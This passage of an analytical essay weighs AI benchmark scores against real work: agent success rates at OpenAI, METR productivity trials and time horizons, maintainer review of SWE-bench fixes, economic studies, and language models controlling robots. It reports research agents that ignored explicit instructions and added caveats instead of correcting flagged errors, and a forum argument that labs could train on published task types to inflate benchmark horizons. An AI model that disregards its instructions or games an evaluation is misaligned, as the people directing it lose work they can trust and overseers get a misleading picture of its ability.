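Researchers also began to delegate longer and more ambitious tasks as the agents improved, which would have held the rate down. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but two tasks that take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. The records therefore support the claim that agents got better at the work they received, but do not show that they got exactly twice as good.

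OpenAI's count of successes may also be inaccurate. An AI agent classified the outcomes for the September report, and OpenAI left out cases with unclear outcomes. If people would have judged those cases differently from the rest, the rates are biased. The automatic judge in the Remote Labor Index passed far more work than people did. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

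The amount of human help behind a success also matters. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with a 35 per cent success rate on much shorter tasks only because an intern may ask for help, whereas the rate measures success without it.

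#### Hours of running time

OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human workday. Fortune (2026) wrongly described this running time as "more than three days of research output". An agent that spends eight hours on a task and fails still adds a full workday to the total, and so do two agents that each spend four hours solving the same problem.

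By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. That month, the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, and the top tenth by usage used at least $23,000 each. These amounts show how much OpenAI invests in agents, and perhaps how useful it expects them to be, but like running time, they don't measure how much research it gets in return.

A less prominent statistic in the September report, the number of requests for technical support, is more convincing. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they had taken their questions to other human-run channels. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. The measure wasn't designed to test AI, and researchers had no reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless they were getting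 good enough help elsewhere. The drop in requests shows a real gain, but only in troubleshooting, where the recorded success rates are also high.

AI companies do research to produce better models, so one could measure the agents' contribution by how fast models improve. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI) discusses an investigation at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. This is important evidence about AI research, but it cannot confirm that scores carry over to ordinary work, because METR measured progress with a capability index.

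#### Research without a clear finish line

OpenAI's researchers say people still supplied most of the main ideas behind its recent models. Some who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with important insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

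AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test. A group based at Princeton obtained the research questions of two unpublished papers from their authors and gave each question to an AI agent, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

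The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. When AI reviews found problems in their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They also stopped after using less than half of their budget and did not follow explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be.

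The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The study also covers only two cases, too few to give a success rate. But the reviewers' preferences cannot explain why the agents ignored a page limit. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using another test, InnovationEval, which provides early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

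People who use the agents at OpenAI value them highly. The company asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. These are expert users with long experience of the tools, but their answers are opinions about productivity, which experienced programmers have badly misjudged before.

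### What happens when programmers use AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

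The models in that trial scored well on coding benchmarks for their time, so the result was a striking case of high scores not carrying over to ordinary work. It is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that programmers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

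METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. The tasks where AI would have helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. OpenAI's records have the opposite problem, since researchers there may give agents only the tasks that agents do well.

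#### Passing the tests and passing review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* compares scores on SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of project maintainers, who decide which changes enter a program. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from the benchmark and would have rejected about half of those that passed its tests.

The maintainers were not perfectly consistent, as they accepted only 68 per cent of the original human fixes, all of which their projects had adopted. METR adjusted for this before concluding that about half of the AI solutions fell short of the maintainers' standards. On average, the share of solutions that maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Newer models did better on both measures, so the benchmark had some criterion validity, but acceptance rose more slowly than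 test scores.

The agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to revise their solutions in response to the maintainers' comments, as programmers usually do after a poor review. The study shows that passing a benchmark is a poor substitute for a review, but it does not show how many of the rejected solutions the agents could have fixed in a second round.

#### More code, but how much more software?

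The 2026 paper *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

A steady reversal rate suggests that the developers did not reach the target by submitting broken code, but it would not reveal working changes that nobody needed. An output target also gives developers a reason to split one large change into two small ones, so the number of pull requests is a less reliable measure at a firm with a target than at one without.

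The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A large increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in releases even if the extra code is useful, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and the rest spent planning, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, as the activity figures suggest, the 36 hours shrink to about 13 and the whole release takes 77. The team can then produce 1.3 times as many releases. To increase that number further, the team would have to speed up the other 64 hours of work.

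The downloads are harder to explain this way. People have limited time to try new programs, so even excellent extra releases might mostly take users from one another. Or the extra programs might be ones that few people want. The study shows that a large gain at one stage of production can mostly disappear before it reaches users. That is a reason to be careful about inferring economic effects from coding scores, but it is not evidence that the scores mismeasure coding ability.

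### Small effects in the economy

The same difficulty arises with the economic evidence that critics of AI often cite. Acemoglu's estimate is the best known. Acemoglu multiplied the assumed share of tasks that companies would automate, 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent on each task:

gain in productivity = 0.046 × 0.144 = about 0.66 per cent over ten years

The estimated saving came from experiments with much earlier AI tools. If newer systems halved the cost of the same tasks, the gain would be 2.3 per cent. If companies automated every exposed task, about 20 per cent of the total, but saved only 14 per cent on each, the gain would be 2.9 per cent. A low estimate for any one input can make the result small, so anyone who disputes the result should specify which input they think is too low.

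Records of what happened after people began using AI are better evidence than a projection. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official data on pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time on average. The chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. The study covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to what agents do now.

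Defenders of benchmarks reply that new technology always spreads slowly. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) notes that even the internet and smartphones took over ten years from their invention to spread widely. Companies have to buy the systems, train staff, change procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. On this account, economic effects should be small for some years even if the high scores are accurate.

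Slow adoption is a reasonable explanation for the gap between scores and work in the economy as a whole, but if it were the full explanation, the gap should nearly vanish where adoption is complete. OpenAI's researchers are about as close to complete adoption as anyone, with the newest models, large budgets and a strong interest in using them. Their agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received. Slow adoption cannot explain those failures, or the ones at Epoch AI, where staff deliberately gave the models the work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to challenge forecasts that rely on benchmarks.

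Missing context better explains some of the failures. A benchmark usually supplies everything the task requires, whereas an employee relies on years of conversations, old files and knowledge of the manager's dislikes. When GDPval appeared in 2025, Transformer observed that models did well on tasks whose requirements fitted into a prompt, and less well in occupations that depend on inferring what people leave unsaid. A model could have all the skill that its scores imply and still fail because it lacks information a colleague would have.

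Models sometimes fail even when they have the context they need. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, and the model still produced a chart with far too much information, while an Epoch AI designer produced a simple one. The Princeton group's agents had written instructions and did not follow them. In such cases, the model made poor use of the information it had, which is a lack of ability that the benchmarks had missed.

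A company could separate the two explanations by giving an agent the same tasks twice, once with only the written brief and once also with the files, past examples and access to colleagues that an employee has. If the agent succeeded only with the extra resources, better records and software connections might be enough to make it useful. If it failed both times, the company would need a better model.

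## What systems trained without bodies know of the physical world

Experiments can test parts of two of the theses about embodiment. The developmental thesis is that a learner needs a body to acquire understanding, and the evidential thesis is that only success in the physical world could convince us a system has understanding. Some experiments compare models with people on the meanings of words for physical things. Others put a language model in control of a robot.

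### Words for what people see, feel and do

Qihui Xu and colleagues had language models rate about 4,400 words by how much people experience each thing through the different senses and parts of the body. People experience a rose mostly through sight and smell, for example, and a football mostly through the feet. The researchers compared the results with ratings from 3,500 people on the senses and movement, and from 829 people on other qualities, such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is. The study began as a preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

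The models agreed well with people on qualities that do not involve the senses, less well on sensory qualities, and least on those involving movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual qualities, even though they had no bodies. The preprint suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts.

The weak agreement on movement is roughly what the developmental thesis predicts. But people rate words from experience, while a model has to estimate what people would say. Its estimate of how much people associate gardening with their feet may be wrong even if it has a lot of accurate information about gardening.

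*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent difference between how people and 21 language models list the properties of abstract concepts. People often mention feelings, social situations and bodily experience. The researchers also found features related to these aspects of meaning inside Google's Gemma models, so the models may hold some of the relevant information without using it as people do.

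Text contains a good deal of information about how colours relate to one another, although colour seems a harder case for a system that learns from text. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared text-trained models' internal representations of colour words with a map of colours in which distance reflects how different the colours look to people. The two matched better than chance, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

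People born blind also learn about colour largely from what others say. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had bodies and other senses, so the study doesn't show whether a learner with neither could reason this way. It suggests that conversation can teach people how a quality works even if they have never perceived it.

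Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested what language models know about space by describing small grids in text. After a few examples of what "left" meant in a grid, GPT-3 could also apply some related words it had not been shown, such as "right", while smaller models struggled. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to a layout. If the same is true of physical space, a model trained mostly on text should need little help to use a robot.

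### How a language model controls a robot

In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break jobs such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but separate software had to move the robot. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google then trained a language model with vision on 130,000 robot demonstrations to produce the gripper's movements itself. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, the design behind many of today's dedicated robot models. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes how RT-2 moved a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who had never appeared in its robot data.

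A general language model can control a robot by writing code. Suppose someone wants a mug on a shelf. The model receives camera images and a list of functions, such as one that finds an object and one that moves the gripper to a given point. It writes a short program that locates the mug, closes the gripper on the handle, lifts the mug and releases it over the shelf. Ordinary software converts each gripper position into angles for the arm's joints. The model then checks new images and revises the program if the mug has slipped. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues built an environment for testing such programs. A model can also control the robot without writing a program, by choosing the gripper's next position each time it sees new images.

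A model can use what it has read. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra found the brake on a simulated forklift by consulting the operator manual of a real Toyota.

Early results were poor when models had to choose every small movement. For the Anthropic report *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model completed 5.5 per cent of its attempts. Understanding Robots gives a score of 86 per cent for MolmoAct, a dedicated model. Several models could write Python programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but none made a humanoid stand up from the floor.

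### First place, and one task in ten

Four months later, general language models ranked first and second in the Robot Intelligence Index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) says that a 400-point lead on the index means odds of 10 to 1 of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 800 points above π0, the best model in the index in October 2024, which implies odds of about 100 to 1 that it would outscore π0.

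Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in the field. RoboDojo, a benchmark from a group of universities, is a useful check because it accepts no commercial funding. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 tasks for real robots. Three people score each real trial under a double-blind procedure.

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the index's leader, 50 times on each of the 42 simulated tasks. Several of the researchers belong to the RoboDojo team. Astra chose gripper positions directly, and software that had learned nothing about the tasks planned the path between them. Astra's average success rate was higher than that of any of the 40 dedicated models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, with the same controls, succeeded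 less than 1 per cent of the time.

| Group of tasks | What they require | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best dedicated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Coping with new objects, clutter and lighting | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | Fine movements, such as putting tubes into a rack | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long-horizon | Many dependent steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | Using something seen earlier | 38.7% | 47.4% |
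| Open | Following unfamiliar instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's first place depends on the choice of tasks. Without the Open group, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7 per cent to 20.4. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* similarly says that even a couple more tasks Astra was weak at might have put another model on top. Astra and the dedicated models also had different help. Developers can train dedicated models on the 100 demonstrations RoboDojo supplies for each task outside the Open group. Astra had no such training for the evaluation, but it received a written description of each task and how it would be scored.

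Real robots are harder. Playground reports that the top language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC's real robots. The model takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 to run for each task it completes. These figures appear to include failed attempts. If so, one attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12.

Results from other laboratories also put general models ahead, though the size of the lead varies. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.1 per cent in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). Nvidia's researchers recorded 74.8 per cent for Astra, against 51.0 for the best dedicated model on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). Each success in Nvidia's set-up cost about $36. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, reached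 83.3 per cent by letting a dedicated model suggest movements for Astra to refine. Their system also succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on real robots.

The models do worse at handling objects than at moving around. In a November test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, nine language models wrote code for a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse. But none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. Across the whole test, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

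Many of the simulations also pause while the model generates a response. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the Galbot Team, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. A real robot would have fallen over long before receiving all the responses, which took more than two and a half hours in total.

### Missing knowledge or poor eyesight

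Astra's weakness in precise work is consistent with the idea that people learn physical skills mainly by practising them. Astra sometimes lifted an object to the wrong height or approached it at the wrong angle even when it seemed to understand the task. However, Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell from their observations whether these errors came from a lack of physical knowledge, poor perception or awkward controls.

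Other experiments suggest that perception and controls cause much of the difficulty. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor that reported which object was at a given point in the image and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent. On a 20-task sample from RoboLab, Wu and colleagues raised Astra's success rate from 65 to 83 per cent by supplying sharper images. They also found that Astra's errors in judging an object's position were about as large as the gripper's errors in failed grasps.

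Better controls also helped in a trial by Robocurve, an independent robotics evaluator, in which GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robotic arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. When it could adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten and took 4 minutes. It improved this much without further training, so it must already have had the necessary physical knowledge.

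A separate experiment with the simulated humanoid is better evidence of missing knowledge. The researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. The models surely knew from reading that fragile things break. They may have lacked a sense of how gently to handle a dish, which people learn by handling dishes and seldom write down. However, a person controlling a remote robot with typed commands might also break dishes.

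### Where the skill came from

The results count against the developmental thesis only if the models learned most of what they needed without a body. The evidence suggests that models up to September did. Across 21 language models in the Robot Intelligence Index, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between a model's rating and its average performance on 13 coding benchmarks. Models that were better at programming were usually better with robots, although size or better training in general could have improved both.

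The newest leaders do not fit this pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which gives it odds of about nine to one of beating a model on the trend line. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the line, or about three to one. Adjusting for general ability as well hardly changes either figure. By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than its predecessor but gained only 70 points on the index.

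Playground believes that the leading laboratories have been training their models specifically for robots, but says its public results cannot identify the cause. Anthropic said in its launch statement for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the model improved even on robotics tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained", which suggests it was trained on other robotics tasks. Better vision or practice with three-dimensional design could also explain the gap, since both would help with robotics tasks without requiring a robot in training. OpenAI promoted the first GPT-6 Astra partly for its 3D modelling.

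OpenAI's account of its robotics work fits the idea that general training carries over to robotics. According to unwire.hk, OpenAI's researchers expected at the start of 2026 to base their robots on video models such as Sora, then found that they could apply general models directly. The company gave this as its reason for merging its robotics team into other departments. It did not disclose how much robot data, if any, went into Astra.

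The case against the developmental thesis is therefore strongest for the first GPT-6 Astra, which Playground used to fit the trend line, and weaker for its successors. If GPT-6.2 Astra practised on millions of simulated robot movements, a defender of the thesis could say that it had bodily experience and improved because of it. Even then, the model would have acquired most of its knowledge of tools, numbers and instructions elsewhere.

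The claim that a learner without a body cannot understand the physical world at all looks wrong on present evidence. In RoboDojo, Astra arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60 per cent of trials, while the best dedicated model managed under 5 per cent. A system that had learned only associations between words could hardly have put the right tiles in the right places. A narrower claim, that some physical skills need practice with a body or a good simulation of one, is still plausible and fits the weak ratings for movement and the failures in precise work.

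### What would count as convincing success

These tests should not yet convince someone who holds the evidential thesis. Tan and Jaiswal asked for lasting success in live, uncontrolled situations, but the tests last minutes and mostly take place in simulations or on tables. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a leading robotics conference in November 2026, concludes that general-purpose robots are still a long way off, despite real gains in benchmark scores.

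RoboDojo also illustrates a difficulty with the thesis. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the task, while GalaxeaVLA, a dedicated model, completed it 90 per cent of the time. A judge who considered only physical success would conclude that GalaxeaVLA understands this part of the game and Astra does not. But RoboDojo provides training demonstrations for that task, and GalaxeaVLA succeeded in fewer than 2 per cent of trials in the Open group, where it had no demonstrations. The judge would learn more by also asking each system to explain its move, or by changing the rules.

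None of these experiments tests the constitutive thesis, that understanding consists partly in bodily engagement with the world. The word ratings record what models say, and under the thesis, saying the right things is not enough for understanding. The robot scores record whether a tile or a bottle ended up in the right place. If Astra had completed every task, one defender of the thesis could have replied that the robot arm had given it a body. Another could have replied that a system that stops to think between movements is calculating, which Dreyfus contrasted with skilful coping. A success rate cannot settle which interpretation is right, because that depends on what counts as a body and as engagement.

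## Whether trends in scores can be used to forecast

Test results describe existing systems, so forecasters usually estimate what next year's systems will do by extending a trend in past results. The trend they use most is the growth in time horizons measured by METR. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. If horizons kept growing at that rate, AI systems would soon complete projects that take people months.

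### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. If METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and an automatic check scores most attempts as pass or fail.

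For each model, METR fits the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln horizon − ln task length)))

The horizon in this formula is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 1, its odds of success are 16 divided by the task length in hours.

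| Length of task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The model's 80 per cent horizon is therefore 4 hours. For any slope, the 80 per cent horizon is the 50 per cent horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/slope), so a slope of 0.5 would reduce it to 1 hour. The slope varies among real models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

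A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose task fails will therefore often gain nothing by running it again.

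### How far the estimates can move

Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, complained in a January 2026 note for METR that many people overstate its precision. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The main reason is a shortage of tasks. In another note in March, METR counted about 230, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and said that the choice of tasks often doubles or halves an estimate. For Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out publicly available tasks, its estimate for that model fell from 12 hours to just over 7.

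Better performance can also lower a model's estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, though its 80 per cent horizon would have nearly doubled. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that four-fifths of individual times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four-fifths of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had actual human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Because the times are noisy, the tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction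 lowers those horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

A trend can be accurate even when the individual estimates are wrong. If every task were really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa therefore trusts the long-run rate, one doubling every six or seven months, more than any one model's horizon. However, errors that affect only the longest tasks can distort the most recent part of the trend. In April, Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real.

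Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025 with a time horizon of nearly 5 hours. From there, the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 18 hours if horizons doubled every seven months, and about 59 hours if they doubled every 3.6 months.

METR reported the faster rate on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year, and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones.

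Models did worse on the tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did this less well than people.

One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, which works well for code and mathematics but badly for choosing a research question. METR's ordinary tasks are also checked automatically, so the models have practised on similar work. Kwa points out that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to write automatically checked tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, which is hard.

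The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore applies to work that software can grade. The judgement tasks do not show how fast models are improving at other work. Models may be improving quickly at designing tests even though none of the results is useful yet. To find out, METR would need to give the same assignment to several generations of models.

### Objections to the tasks and to the 50 per cent bar

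Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR had rated its own tasks for "messiness", or features of real work such as a changing environment or serious consequences for mistakes. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. This is a fair objection to the level of the horizons, but we cannot tell from a low success rate at one time how fast the rate is rising.

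Witkin also objects that METR timed only about three people per task, recruited them mainly through its employees' contacts, and paid them by the hour, so that slow workers earned more. But METR also paid bonuses for speed. If a task takes people four hours on average, someone paid $80 an hour would earn another $80 by taking an extra hour, but a $320 bonus by finishing faster than everyone else. If the incentives slowed everyone by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change. Still, about three people recruited mainly through staff contacts are a poor basis for estimating how long a task takes people in general.

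Witkin also worries about contamination, because about a third of the main set of tasks had public solutions. METR partly addressed this in March, when it excluded the public tasks and found that most models' 50 per cent horizons moved by only 5 to 10 per cent. Opus 4.6 was the exception, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

That check cannot detect training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and that as few as 14 of them fell in the range of a few hours, which mattered most for the best models at the time. Most of the tasks in that range were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. A company could buy or generate training data for those skills, and its models' horizons would rise faster than their general ability.

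In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, which alarmed many people online. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent is a low bar, because the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. A company that sends an agent's work straight to customers needs a rate closer to 99 per cent.

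How much this matters for a forecast depends on whether the horizons at higher success rates follow the same trend. In the invented example with a slope of 1, the 80 per cent horizon is two doublings behind the 50 per cent horizon, or about seven months at the current rate. The 99 per cent horizon would be about 10 minutes, which is between six and seven doublings behind, or about two years. On these assumptions, Marcus's objection pushes back the forecast dates but doesn't refute the forecast.

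Nobody has measured a 99 per cent horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the 50 and 80 per cent trends, because those two are so similar. This is plausible, but Marcus is right that no data confirm it.

### Time horizons inside AI companies

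Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares benchmark horizons with companies' records of their own research. According to this analysis, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly takes over its own development, overestimated these horizons by more than a factor of 100.

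Extrapolation explains only a small part of the gap. METR's measured 80 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's.

Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for faults in the agents' tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Some adjustment is necessary because an 80 per cent horizon is very sensitive to such requests. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 1, but 15 per cent of the requests it receives are impossible. To succeed on 80 per cent of all requests, it must succeed on 94 per cent of the possible ones, which it can do only when they take an hour or less. The impossible requests therefore lower its 80 per cent horizon from 4 hours to 1, although the model is no worse. They lower its 50 per cent horizon much less, from 16 hours to about 11. Naam says that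 the uncertainty in the adjustment does not change the overall conclusions much.

The two kinds of record also measure task length differently. METR's figures come from contractors who have never seen the project before, while OpenAI's are estimates of the human work involved in tasks from its own research. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster than METR's contractors. A task that METR would list as five hours could then appear in OpenAI's records as half an hour. Dividing by ten reduces Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Ten is the upper limit for this correction, so the true gaps are probably larger than 3 and 4, but likely much smaller than 33 and 41.

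Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Part of the difference may come from the harder work that OpenAI's researchers began to delegate, since METR's tasks stay fixed. The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check on the growth. They cover tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours. Placing each group at the geometric middle of its range and drawing METR's curve through the two rates gives these horizons:

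| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 × | 5 months |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 × | 19 months |

At 80 per cent, the result supports Naam. At 50 per cent, the horizon inside OpenAI grew nearly as fast as METR's. The 2 hours 13 minutes reached in October is about a seventh of Mythos Preview's 16 hours, but the contractors' unfamiliarity with the work could explain that gap. The 80 per cent figures are less reliable because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any it was fitted to, and the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, the agents may have become much better at long tasks while continuing to fail on a fair number of short ones, and a forecaster would need both the 50 and 80 per cent horizons to see this.

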